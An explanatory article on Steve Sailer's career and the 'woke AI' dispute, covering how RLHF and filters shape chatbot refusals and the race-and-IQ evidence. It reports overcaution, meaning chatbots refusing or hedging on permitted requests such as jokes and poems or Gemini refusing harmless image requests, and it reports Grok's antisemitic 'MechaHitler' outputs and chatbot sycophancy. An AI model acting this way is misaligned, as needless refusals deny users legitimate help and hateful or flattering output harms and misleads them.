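# Steve Sailer on ChatGPT's political guardrails and "woke AI"

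## Who Steve Sailer is and how chatbots are taught to refuse

Steve Sailer, born in 1958, is an American right-wing columnist and blogger who writes mostly about race, intelligence, crime, sex differences and immigration. The same subjects are central to a dispute about chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Critics on the right complained that these programs refused some requests outright, qualified other answers too heavily (hedging), and treated otherwise identical requests differently depending on the group, person or party named (asymmetric answers). They called such systems "woke AI", meaning AI that favours progressive views. The complaints concern the chatbots' guardrails, a loose term for any training, instruction or filter that makes a chatbot refuse or soften an answer.

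Helen Andrews opened *Behind Steve Sailer’s Rise*, her 2023 profile of Sailer in Compact, by reporting that ChatGPT would not write a tweet in his style because his tweets "often contain controversial and divisive content".

### A career outside the mainstream

Sailer earned an MBA at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1982 and then spent almost two decades in business, including work on consumer data from grocery scanners. In the 1990s he began writing for the conservative magazine National Review, which let him go in 1997. Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), a fiercely disputed book on intelligence and social class, reviewed Sailer's work in *Plain Speaking* for the Claremont Review of Books. Murray writes that a bout with cancer led Sailer to give up marketing research for writing. The two met in 1999 in an online group Sailer had set up to discuss "human biodiversity",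 his term for biological differences between human populations.

Most of his output since then has appeared on small or fringe sites. He wrote a weekly column for Taki's Magazine, contributed for years to the anti-immigration site VDARE, and kept a daily blog, iSteve, which later moved to the Unz Review. Readers helped pay for it. In a year-end post, Sailer (2012) asked for donations and said they could be made tax-deductible by giving through VDARE. He now writes a Substack newsletter, which the directory entry Reletter's *Steve Sailer* lists as daily, with thousands of paid subscribers. His anthology *Noticing: An Essential Reader, 1973–2023* runs to 468 pages. The publisher's page, Passage Press' *Noticing*, carries a blurb from the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who expects historians to revere Sailer.

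### What "noticing" means

The title is Sailer's word for pointing out group patterns that he thinks polite opinion ignores. He starts with something he has seen in ordinary life, looks for statistics on it, and treats the two as evidence about the same thing. "There is only one reality out there," he writes in a passage that Murray quotes. Another admiring review, The Federalist's *America’s Most Controversial Columnist Is Its Most Prophetic* (2024), quotes him as saying that noticing "isn't all that hard to do if only you let yourself". This view is behind his slogan that political correctness is a war on noticing.

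One of Sailer's rules of thumb is that the gunman in a mass shooting was probably black if the first reports give more wounded than killed, and probably white if they give more killed than wounded. In *Yes, I Read Steve Sailer*, Richwine offers an explanation. He says a few extremists with rifles kill a large share of the people they hit, while more common shootings start with a petty quarrel and involve someone firing a handgun wildly into a crowd. The rule is at least testable, but neither Richwine nor The Federalist, which also cites it, reports how often it is right.

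Sailer also says he has read hundreds of articles that blame racism for the gap in test scores between black and white pupils, yet he knows of no district, among thousands in America, where black pupils score higher. If he is right about the pattern, it counts against explanations that blame particular districts. It does not distinguish an inherited difference from a nationwide environmental one, such as a difference in family wealth, because both would produce the same gap almost everywhere.

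Sailer argues that races differ in average intelligence and that the difference probably has a genetic component. The Critic's *Why this new book will pass unnoticed* (2024), a sympathetic but mixed review, gives this view as almost the whole reason mainstream outlets shun him. It also notes that many specialists think he is wrong. The psychologist Richard Nisbett argues that environment is the dominant influence on intelligence. James Flynn, who spent much of his career arguing against the hereditarian view, documented long-term rises in IQ scores around the world that were too fast for genetic change to explain.

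Because of this, "noticer" has taken on a second meaning. In *The Far Right Is Becoming Obsessed With Race and IQ*, an article for The Atlantic, Breland (2024) writes that parts of the right use the word as thinly veiled shorthand for someone who believes in "race science", the doctrine that racial inequities are biological.

### Admirers, critics and "citizenism"

The case for reading Sailer rests largely on his forecasts. His admirers point to a 2003 article, reprinted in an annual collection of the best American science writing, which argued that widespread cousin marriage would hinder nation-building in Iraq. They also cite his advice in 2000 that Republicans should seek a larger share of the white vote rather than chase minority voters, and his prediction in 2014 that transgender issues would be the next front in the culture war. Compact also credits him with drawing attention to doubts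 about a November 2014 Rolling Stone story of a gang rape at the University of Virginia, which the magazine later had to retract. The journalist Richard Bradley first raised the doubts on a personal blog, but almost no one noticed until Sailer linked to them ten days after the story appeared.

These are real successes, but the reviewers who cite them are friendly, and none of them counts the misses. Most worked from an anthology of what Murray calls his greatest hits.

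His critics focus on his claims about groups. Breland calls him one of the most prominent peddlers of race science in the United States. The Nation's *Why Racists (and Liberals!) Keep Writing for ‘Quillette’* treats "human biodiversity" as a euphemism for a campaign of scientific racism that Sailer launched in 1996. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, has called him a white supremacist and quotes a 2021 column in which he asked whether it was racist to dismiss fears of anti-white violence on the ground that African-Americans could not organise it. Some of the criticism came from the right. In 2005 John Podhoretz, at National Review, called Sailer's remark after Hurricane Katrina that black Americans tend to have poorer native judgment "shockingly racist".

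Murray checked all 600 or so uses of "black" or "African American" in *Noticing* and found wisecracks, but no slurs and no animus towards black people as a group. This is useful to know about the book, but it settles less than Murray suggests, because an anthology includes only some of a writer's work and a writer can claim in even-tempered prose that a group is less able on average.

Sailer denies being a racist or a white nationalist and calls himself a "citizenist". He wants Americans to give the welfare of their current fellow citizens more weight than that of foreigners, and the state to treat citizens equally regardless of race. He compares the country to a publicly traded company, whose managers have a duty to current shareholders and may not sell new shares cheaply to outsiders. He uses this comparison to argue for limits on immigration. He developed citizenism partly in a debate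 with Jared Taylor, a white nationalist, as an alternative to Taylor's politics. Open Borders, a site that argues against Sailer's position, collects his definitions of citizenism.

In an exchange at Econlib (2014), the economist Bryan Caplan discussed a hypothetical law forbidding people with below-average incomes to have children. Sailer commented that English society had worked much that way from 1200 to 1800 and added, with evident irony, that everyone knew how badly that had turned out. Caplan granted that Sailer acknowledges moral limits in the abstract, but objected that they rarely affect his judgment of concrete cases and that he deliberately keeps people unsure where he stands. Sailer replied that he was "a moderate who takes reasonable positions" and that appreciating what earlier generations went through did not mean wishing it on later ones. The Critic finds no fascism in his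 essays, but points out that one of his regular outlets had recently run an article calling opposition to Jews a moral imperative.

### From base model to guardrail

So a company that wanted its chatbot to avoid racial controversy had good reason to worry about a request for a Sailer tweet. But ChatGPT could have declined even if OpenAI had written no rule about him. Both refusals and political slant, in either direction, can arise at several points between the raw training text and the finished product, whether or not anyone intends them.

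Training begins with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Engineers feed a neural network web pages, books and other writing, and adjust it to assign a higher probability to the word that comes next. The resulting model continues documents rather than answering questions. Given the words "Write a tweet in the style of Steve Sailer", it might produce a tweet, five more writing exercises, or a news story about the assignment. It has no settled habit of refusing. Slant can enter through the choice of text. If journalists and academics lean one way and wrote much of the training text, the model's most likely continuations may lean the same way. Companies also filter the text for quality, and a filter based on encyclopaedias and edited prose will remove more blog comments than newspaper articles.

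The next stage, fine-tuning, teaches the model to behave as an assistant. People write sample requests and good answers, and engineers train the model on those examples. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and later work on InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed. The contractors worked from written guidance, which is one way that a content policy, a company's written rules on what its model should not produce, can affect the model. With this method, the model imitates answers by people who had the policy in mind rather than looking the policy up. ChatGPT explained its refusal of the tweet by appealing to "OpenAI's values of promoting kindness and respect". It produced that phrase in the same way as any other sentence, so the phrase is poor evidence that OpenAI had a rule in those words.

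A slant can enter here through the instructions or through gaps in the examples. Suppose the writers include twenty refusals of jokes about women and none of jokes about men, because nobody thought to ask for jokes about men. The model may learn that difference as if it were a rule.

Writing good answers is slow, and judging them is quicker. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters prefer. The model produces two or more answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula turns two scores into a probability:

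P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In an invented example, a user asks a question about crime and race. A hedged answer scores 1.0 and a blunt one scores −0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose the hedged answer about 82% of the time. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.0 and 9.5 would give the same result. With no gap the formula gives 50%, and with a gap of 3 it gives about 95%. Training starts from the raters' actual choices and adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit them.

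The raters' politics could matter at this point, as could the guidance they receive on what counts as harmful. One rater may prefer the hedged answer because it is more accurate, another because it is more polite, and a third because the blunt one offends their politics, but the reward model reduces all three motives to a single number. Raters also disagree. OpenAI reported that its InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the scores reflect whichever view was more common in a small group.

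Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty, whose strength engineers set with a number β, holds the chatbot near its fine-tuned starting point. If training reaches the exact optimum of this trade-off, the odds of A against B become

new odds = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

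Suppose the chatbot gave the hedged and the blunt answer equally often before this training. With β = 1, the gap of 1.5 yields odds of about 4.5 to 1, so the chatbot hedges 82% of the time, as often as the raters would. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, the odds rise to about 403 to 1, and it hedges 99.8% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still make a preference that nearly one rater in five did not share look like a fixed rule. The chatbot may also overshoot by adding stock disclaimers to its answers to harmless questions because those disclaimers scored well on sensitive ones.

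System instructions and filters also shape a chatbot's answers from outside the trained model. System instructions are text that the company places before the user's conversation, usually hidden from the user. They might tell the chatbot to stay neutral on contested political questions, though deciding which questions are contested is itself a political judgment. Filters are separate programs that score a request or a draft answer and block it if the score is above a threshold. If a filter scores an insult to one group higher than the same insult to another, the chatbot's answers will be asymmetric even if the model has no such tendency. A company can change an instruction or a threshold in an afternoon without retraining the model, so a chatbot may refuse a request one week and answer it the next.

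## What Sailer said about ChatGPT and other chatbots

About a dozen searches found no column or post by Sailer on ChatGPT or any other chatbot, though he may have written one. Khan's summary of a recent podcast, in *Richard Hanania and Steve Sailer*, lists only one new technology for Sailer's half of the episode, the robot taxi. A guess at his opinion of chatbots based on his reputation could be wrong. Khan says that in the same episode Sailer defends affirmative action for black Americans, "likely to the surprise of many". Aporia advertises its interview with him, *The Art of Noticing*, with the question of whether he is "really a hereditarian", meaning someone who believes that genes explain much of the difference in average intelligence between races.

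### The refused tweet

Helen Andrews's March 2023 article in Compact lists the chatbot's refusal alongside publications afraid to cite Sailer, journalists afraid to be seen interacting with him on Twitter, and a Florida professor whose university disciplined him for linking to a Sailer article. Andrews thus treats the refusal as another case of ostracism. But a language model could refuse simply because its training text often puts Sailer's name near words like "controversial", whereas an editor who avoids him is worried about the consequences of publishing him.

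Andrews writes as if ChatGPT will always respond this way, but her opening doesn't give the exact prompt, model version or number of attempts. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one try and a tweet on the next. Even a consistent refusal would show only that ChatGPT declined to imitate one named writer. To find out whether his politics were the reason, someone would have to ask repeatedly for tweets in the style of Sailer, equally combative writers on the left, and milder conservatives. The critics would have a much stronger case if ChatGPT refused to imitate Sailer but imitated his left-wing counterparts than if it refused the combative writers on both sides, which would mean it was avoiding controversy.

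OpenAI had written guidance on sensitive subjects at the time. Three weeks before Andrews's article, *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) described in Fortune how ChatGPT was supposed to handle "tricky topics" such as hate, violence and sex. A request for pornography, for example, should get the reply "I can't answer that." A tweet in the style of a writer known for his remarks on race could easily come close to breaking a rule on hateful content. Though not a ban on right-wing writers, such a rule could affect them more in practice if the people who trained the model were quicker to see hate in right-wing remarks.

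Chatbots can also block names for reasons that have little to do with politics. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever a prompt contained the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Jonathan Turley, a regular Fox News contributor. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes OpenAI as saying that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name. Turley had complained publicly in 2023 that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, so it seems more likely that OpenAI blocked his name for fear of a libel suit than because of his opinions.

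The Sailer refusal probably had a different cause. The blocked names produced an error and ended the conversation, whereas Andrews got a polite sentence explaining why, which looks more like an answer the model had learned to give.

### What counts as a withheld fact

The complaint that chatbots conceal true statements about race is more serious than the complaint that they refuse to write an imitation tweet, because that refusal hides no information about the world. Sailer made a similar complaint about scientists long before ChatGPT existed. Sailer (2005) wrote on his blog that authority figures had for years assured the public that people from different parts of the world have no average genetic differences in brain function, and that "they've been yanking our chains".

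The occasion was new research suggesting that humans were still evolving quickly, almost certainly the geneticist Bruce Lahn's work on microcephalin and ASPM, two genes involved in brain growth. Lahn's team had found that certain variants of these genes were more common in some regions than in others, but this did not show whether the variants affected mental ability. In 2007 the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, a leading hereditarian, looked for such a link and found none.

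The distinction between a measurement and its explanation also matters in the argument about race and IQ. Average scores differ between groups. *Racial IQ Differences among Transracial Adoptees*, a paper that argues against a genetic explanation, says so in its first sentence and adds that the reasons "remain controversial". Crime figures also differ. In the FBI's statistics for 2019, about half of the adults arrested for murder were black, compared with about one in seven people in the country. Arrests are an imperfect measure of who commits crimes, but death certificates show a similarly large gap among victims. A chatbot that refuses to give such figures when asked is withholding facts. The figures do not show what causes the differences, and the claim that genes cause them is disputed.

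Greenspan (2022), in *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence*, accepts that genetic variation influences cognitive ability but calls the inferences that some people draw about racial differences "highly dubious". The difficulty lies in what heritability means. It is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance.

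*Diversity and its causes* reviews the work of the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who gave the classic illustration. Someone sows half a handful of mixed seed in good soil and the other half in poor soil, keeping conditions uniform within each plot. Any difference in height between two plants in the same plot is genetic, so heritability within each plot is 100%. Yet the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

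Hereditarians have a quantitative reply to this example. It goes back to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who in 1969 called a genetic contribution to the IQ gap between black and white Americans a "not unreasonable hypothesis". Jensen put the heritability of IQ at about 80%. That leaves 20% of the variance to the environment, so one standard deviation of environmental influence shifts scores by √0.2, or about 0.45, of a standard deviation. If environment alone caused a gap of one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, between two groups, their average environments would have to differ by 1/0.45, or about 2.2, environmental standard deviations. If environments follow a bell curve, the average member of the lower-scoring group would then have a worse environment than about 99% of the other group. Hereditarians find such a large difference implausible.

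This argument depends heavily on the 80% heritability figure. Feldman writes in *Echoes of the Past* (2014) that numerous geneticists and statisticians found errors in the data and methods behind it. If heritability is 50%, the required difference in environments falls to 1.4 standard deviations, which is still large but much less extreme.

The calculation also assumes that the differences between the groups come from the same influences that cause variation within them. Discrimination that affects nearly everyone in one group and nobody in the other would add little to the variation within either. James Flynn documented IQ scores rising by about 15 points in two generations in some countries, so environments can evidently differ enough to produce a gap of that size.

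Jensen also concluded that educational programmes could not close the gap. *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience* calls this a mistake, because high heritability does not prevent intervention from changing a trait. Short-sightedness, for example, is highly heritable, but glasses correct it.

Hereditarians have looked for more direct evidence. Rushton, Bons and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences*, used Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. They compared 199 pairs of identical and fraternal twins, aged five to seven, to estimate how heritable success was on each of 36 puzzles. They then checked whether the twins differed most from a sample of 94 Serbian Roma on the more heritable puzzles. The correlation was a modest 0.32, the same as the correlation with their estimates of environmental influence,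 so this first study gives no reason to prefer a genetic explanation to an environmental one.

In a second study, of 152 pairs of adult twins raised apart, only the genetic correlation remained significant after statistical corrections. This is better evidence for the hereditarian side, but it has a more mundane explanation. Puzzles that separate strong solvers from weak ones more sharply will tend to have higher measured heritability and to show a wider gap between any two groups with different averages, whatever caused the difference.

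Adoption studies should be more informative, because they change the home a child grows up in. Hereditarians cite studies of children raised by white parents in which East Asian adoptees scored highest and black adoptees lowest, which they take as evidence that ancestry mattered more than home. *Racial IQ Differences among Transracial Adoptees* reanalyses this evidence and attributes the East Asian advantage to outdated test norms and the general benefit of being adopted. It finds that most of the black disadvantage disappears after accounting for other adoption studies and for children who dropped out of the main study, in Minnesota, between rounds of testing. The paper tentatively concludes that the three groups would score about the same if they grew up in the same environment. These studies are small, though, and black and white adoptees who share a home may still be treated differently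 outside it.

In a 1976 resolution, the Genetics Society of America found no convincing evidence for or against an appreciable genetic difference in intelligence between races, as *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* recounts. Specialists have since criticized the hereditarian case extensively, and nobody has established it, so a chatbot that declines to state it as fact is not suppressing settled knowledge. A chatbot would overstate the evidence in the other direction if it told users that geneticists had proved the genetic contribution to be zero. Refusing to discuss the subject at all would leave users unable to distinguish the measured gap from the theory about it.

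By 2025 ChatGPT would discuss at least some of this. In Replication Index's *ChatGPT Recommends Retraction of Racist Article in the Journal “Intelligence”* (2025), a blogger describes going through the arguments for and against retracting a 2010 paper by Richard Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg with ChatGPT. The paper had defended estimates of "national IQs" partly on the ground that they correlate with skin colour. ChatGPT recommended retraction. This was a single exchange, and the blogger already thought the paper racist, which may have influenced the answer because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

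The answer gave two reasons, that some published work is scientifically unsound and that it "perpetuates harmful ideologies". A critic of "woke AI" could fairly object to the second, which is a moral judgment about publishing. The first can be checked. According to *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*, Lynn and his co-author Tatu Vanhanen had estimated the average IQ of Equatorial Guinea from scores at a school for handicapped and brain-damaged children in Spain. Comparisons between countries had also left out some higher-scoring African samples without justification.

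## The wider "woke AI" criticism and the rival explanations

The writers who turned "woke AI" into a political cause relied mostly on poems, jokes and thought experiments, which users began posting within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In January 2023 National Review reported that the chatbot would write a story in which Hillary Clinton won the presidency, or one in which voter suppression cost Stacey Abrams the 2018 election for governor of Georgia. ChatGPT refused the right-wing equivalents, citing the danger of "misinformation". Users also found that it would write an admiring poem about Joe Biden, whom it called a "champion of the working class", but not one about Donald Trump. Awesome Capital's *Woke ChatGPT's 'built-in ideological bias' could do more harm than good* (2023), a blog's repost of a press article, reported that the chatbot readily told jokes about men but called jokes about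 women "derogatory or demeaning".

Some of these pairs are better evidence than others. A story in which Clinton won in 2016 is obvious fiction, whereas a story in which Trump won in 2020 repeats a false claim that millions of people believed. A rule against election misinformation could treat the two stories differently without regard to party. The Abrams story is harder to excuse this way, because her supporters did blame voter suppression. The jokes are the cleanest comparison because only one word changes.

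James Joyner, a professor of security studies, tried that comparison after reading a list of such examples in the Daily Mail. In Outside the Beltway's *WokeGPT?*, he admits he expected a silly story. But ChatGPT gave the stock refusal for women and something quite different for men, and Joyner concluded that the inconsistency was "clearly ideologically motivated". One try each way shows that the difference was not a faked screenshot, but it is not evidence of motive. In *Is ChatGPT Woke?*, the blogger Patterico (2023) looked for the same kind of bias and found "no real evidence of the sort conservatives have been citing". Both could be right, because the answers vary from one attempt to the next and OpenAI kept changing the model.

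In the most famous example, which involved no comparison, users asked ChatGPT whether it would be acceptable to utter a racial slur if nothing else could stop a nuclear bomb, and it answered that it never was. Elon Musk called this "concerning". National Review's *Why You Can't Make ChatBotAI Say Racial Slurs, No Matter What* took a calmer view, noting that the answer called the scenario hypothetical. It quoted a friend of the writer's who thought the result natural for a program that "lives" in "a world of pure discourse", where speech is the only possible source of harm. A gap in the training examples could also explain the answer, if none of them showed a case where using a slur prevented a disaster.

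Musk soon acted on the complaint. According to a news report that a reader quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he approached researchers about a new laboratory to build an alternative to ChatGPT. The report's headline was about fighting "woke AI". His company xAI released the chatbot Grok in November 2023. OpenAI responded in February 2023 by publishing the rules its human reviewers used for controversial topics, as The Verge reported in *As conservatives criticize 'woke AI,' here are ChatGPT's rules*. By that June, ChatGPT would praise Trump in verse and grudgingly list reasons why climate change might be a hoax. The viral examples therefore describe a version of ChatGPT that existed for only a few months, but the argument they started about causes continued for longer.

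### Design, caution or inheritance

Brian Chau, a mathematician and software engineer, made the most detailed case that OpenAI had deliberately built in the slant. Writing for UnHerd (2022), Chau pointed to the company's content filter, which flags text in categories such as hate and violence. To train it, OpenAI's researchers filled in templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was an ethnic group and as safe if it was an object such as a black blanket. Chau expected such a filter to flag true statistics too, such as surveys in which Americans describe themselves as more self-interested than other nationalities do.

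This resembles Sailer's complaint about scientists, though Chau cites the commentator Richard Hanania, not Sailer. It is also only a prediction, because Chau reports no scores for statistical statements, and a survey result is a different kind of sentence from a blanket insult. A filter that only flags text also could not have written the polite explanations that came with ChatGPT's refusals.

Chau's better evidence is an OpenAI paper on adjusting a language model to "predefined norms" with "surprisingly few samples". A forum post, *OpenAI's bias 'correction' explained*, reproduces the norms, which OpenAI based largely on human rights law and "Western social movements for human equality". Almost nobody would object to some of them, such as opposing terrorism, but others are more contestable, such as opposing "human injustices and inequalities, or work that exacerbates either". On politics,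 the model is supposed to be "nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law". That exception could apply so widely that the rule has little effect, because people on opposite sides of issues such as abortion both say they are defending human rights.

In *Why it's easy to Brainwash ChatGPT (OpenAI series, Part 2)*, published in From the New World, Chau explains why so few examples would be enough. The base model can already write like a progressive columnist, a conservative one or anyone else well represented in its training text. Further training only has to select one of those voices for a given subject. Chau adds that this makes the slant just as easy to reverse.

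The paper shows that OpenAI's researchers chose values and knew how to train a model on them. However, it describes an experiment on GPT-3, an older model, and does not show whether OpenAI used the same examples for ChatGPT or whether the researchers wanted to help one party. Chau looked up the people who wrote the filter paper, found no overt partisans, and blamed discrimination law for pushing companies towards this kind of caution.

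Caution is a plausible motive in its own right. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay and took it down within 24 hours, after internet trolls got it to praise Hitler and wish death on feminists. Companies that have released chatbots since then have known that a similar failure could embarrass them. Tay's worst outputs were racist, antisemitic and misogynist, so a nervous company would guard most heavily against outputs of that kind. OpenAI could therefore have worried more about headlines on sexist jokes about women than on jokes about men, even if nobody there disliked men.

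That account explains the jokes better than the law does, since American law also forbids sex discrimination against men. It explains the poems less well. Joyner accepted fear of another Tay as a reason for putting many subjects off limits, but thought it did little to explain why Biden got a poem and Trump did not. A company might avoid praising Trump for fear of bad press, but its caution would then depend on which politicians journalists find offensive, and a conservative would reasonably call that an indirect political bias.

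John-Clark Levin, who calls himself a friendly critic of the right, proposed a third explanation in *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (2023), an essay for the conservative journal The American Mind. Levin accepts that ChatGPT leaned left at launch but argues that nobody planned it. He says that training a model to be accurate makes it favour established sources, which are right more often than a random blogger and whose authors tend to be liberal. His more original argument is that a model under heavy pressure to avoid toxic text may also learn to avoid mainstream conservative subjects. On the far-right forums he describes, slurs and threats appear next to praise of Trump and links to mainstream conservative sites. He says left-wing extremists are usually more careful in public, and the few who call for violence seldom admire Biden.

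To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 5% of the posts praising one politician contain slurs, compared with 0.5% for a rival. A system that judges only by the name will rate the first politician as ten times riskier, even though 95% of the posts praising that politician are clean. If the penalty for toxic output is large enough, the system can do better by refusing to write a poem about the first politician while still writing one about the rival.

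Levin has less evidence for this than the essay's confident tone suggests. ChatGPT told one user that Trump was "widely associated with hate speech", and Levin treats this as a clue to how the model worked, but it is no better as evidence than ChatGPT's explanation for refusing the Sailer tweet. Levin also argues that the human testers were unlikely to have taught it intersectional feminism, because most were Kenyan workers on as little as $1.32 an hour. But Time magazine, which revealed the Kenyan work in January 2023, reported that these workers labelled toxic passages to train a filter. A different group of contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT.

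In a report for the Manhattan Institute, David Rozado, a researcher who tested ChatGPT's political answers, listed possible causes of political bias in its answers, including biased raters, biased instructions to raters, and intentional or unintentional design decisions. He added in Campus Reform's *Q+A* that nobody outside OpenAI could know which of them mattered, and called for independent audits with access to the training data and filters. The causes can also work together, as when a company afraid of scandal writes vague rules and its raters apply them unevenly.

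### When the "left-wing" answer is an expert finding

All three explanations assume that a slant exists. The economist Paul Krugman disputes this for some subjects in *The Road to MechaHitler*, a July 2025 post. He asked Google whether climate change is real and whether tax cuts pay for themselves. According to the automatic summaries, human activity is the main cause of climate change, and tax cuts rarely, if ever, fully pay for themselves. Many Republicans would call both answers left-wing, but Krugman thinks they simply report what specialists have found, which he says language models usually summarise well.

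On those two questions Krugman is right, and a chatbot that took a middle position would be less accurate. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports, for example, that Grok called climate change a serious threat but added that its immediacy "depends on perspective" and criticized "extreme rhetoric on both sides". Other leading chatbots did not answer this way.

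But no expert finding justifies telling jokes about men but not women, or writing a poem for Biden but not Trump. National Review's case also rested partly on questions that weren't purely factual. ChatGPT stated flatly that transgender women are women, while a Pew poll in May 2022 found that 60% of Americans thought sex assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, up from 54% in 2017. The magazine wanted an open, democratic debate about which values to build into such systems. Polls can't settle questions of fact, so they would be a poor reason for ChatGPT to hedge about climate change, but they are a better reason for it not to present one side's definition as settled when people disagree partly about how to use a word.

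### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024 the dispute moved to Google, whose chatbot Gemini had just gained the ability to draw people. An account on X called End Wokeness posted Gemini's pictures of America's Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope, none of whom was shown as white. Other users asked for German soldiers of 1943 and got black and Asian men in Wehrmacht uniforms. Mike Solana wrote in *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic*, for the technology publication Pirate Wires, that he had assumed the screenshots were fake until Gemini produced similar pictures for him. Gemini often refused requests for pictures of white people but accepted the same requests for other groups.

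Solana suspected that Gemini was adding invisible words to users' requests, since "diverse" kept turning up in its replies. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) drew the same conclusion from the captions. Gemini passed its image requests to a separate model, Imagen 2, so the words could easily have been added at that step. A user might type "a German soldier in 1943", and Imagen 2 might receive, and then draw, something closer to "German soldiers in 1943, diverse ethnicities and genders".

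OpenAI had already announced in July 2022 that its image generator DALL-E 2 would vary the race and sex of people in its pictures when a request did not specify them. Users who entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" sometimes got a sign reading "black" or "female".

Google never confirmed that it had rewritten prompts. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) mentioned only "tuning". He explained that Google has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan added that the model had separately become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further in a note to staff,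 writing that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", according to Michigan Public (2024).

Google admits that it chose to diversify its images. Solana and Quillette treat the historical errors as part of the same design, but the errors look like the results of a crude rule that nobody had restricted to modern, unspecified people. Nobody trying to flatter minorities would put them in Nazi uniforms, and Google had no reason to misrepresent its own founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whom Gemini drew as Asian. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024), in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*, also favours overcorrection as the explanation, noting that earlier image searches for phrases such as "beautiful skin" had returned mostly white faces.

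The critics still have a good point about the direction of Gemini's changes. Solana found that it diversified scenes that were historically white but left traditionally non-white ones alone. A correction aimed only at too many white faces would produce that pattern, while a neutral rule about variety would not, and choosing to correct only that error had political content. Raghavan's statement also does not explain why Gemini was too cautious about requests for white people in particular. Levin's theory might, since phrases celebrating white people are common in white nationalist writing, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

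Quillette asks why no one at Google noticed the problem, which a tester could have found by typing "Viking". It blames a culture in which employees had learned not to voice politically awkward observations, and recalls that Google fired the engineer James Damore after he questioned its diversity policies. Haste could also explain the lapse, because Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI. Pichai's promise of more testing and better launch procedures is consistent with either explanation.

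Chau thought Google's technical paper on Gemini contained proof of intent. In *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, published in From the New World, Chau singled out a passage on bias tests in which models were scoring close to 99%, and took it as evidence of near-total ideological conformity. Tests of this kind measure something much narrower. Winogender, a widely used example, checks whether a model assumes from a person's job that a pronoun refers to a man or a woman. A high score on such a test does very little to explain why an image generator would refuse to draw a white family.

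Gemini's written answers are harder to explain by a bad rule about pictures. Ross Douthat (2024) collected several in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, a column for The New York Times. Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. It refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras, yet treated cannibalism as a morally complicated issue. Douthat therefore considered "woke A.I." a technical description, not an insult. Users chose these examples because they were funny, so the examples cannot show how often Gemini answered this way. They are still better evidence of a general slant than the Viking images are.

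Criticism also came from outside the right. Noahpinion's *This is not a good way to fight racism in America* mocked the images and argued against shortcuts to a multiracial society. Republican officials wanted Google's internal records. Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, asked for all documents on Gemini's content moderation, and Montana's attorney general accused Google of "deliberately" giving inaccurate information. Internal messages could in principle show what Google's engineers intended, which screenshots cannot show.

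### Grok and the federal order

Musk had presented Grok as the answer to "woke AI". In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X, recommended rounding up Jews, and called itself "MechaHitler". Its instructions at the time were to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

Jonah Goldberg, a conservative critic of Musk, thinks the instruction was only part of the cause. In The Dispatch's *Artificial Unintelligence* (2025), he also blames training on social media, where antisemitism is plentiful, and users who goaded Grok into going further. He argues that the instruction was dangerous even with its condition about evidence, because "politically incorrect" covers both true statements, such as that men are on average stronger than women, and lies, such as that Jews drink children's blood. A model that has learned the phrase as a single category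 may produce the lies along with the truths. xAI's explanation supports the point about goading. The company apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

One company's failure is not enough to establish Krugman's conclusion that nobody can make a chatbot friendly to Trump's movement "without also making it vile and insane". Grok's climate answers had moved to the right without any praise of Hitler. The episode does undermine the hope that a chatbot will tell the truth once its guardrails are removed. Without them, its answers depend on its training text, its new instructions and the people talking to it.

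Two weeks later, on 23 July, President Trump signed an executive order that the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). A January order had already called for AI "free from ideological bias", according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. The July order applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. It gives three examples of the problem, none of them about Grok: Gemini's historical figures, a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a model that would not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

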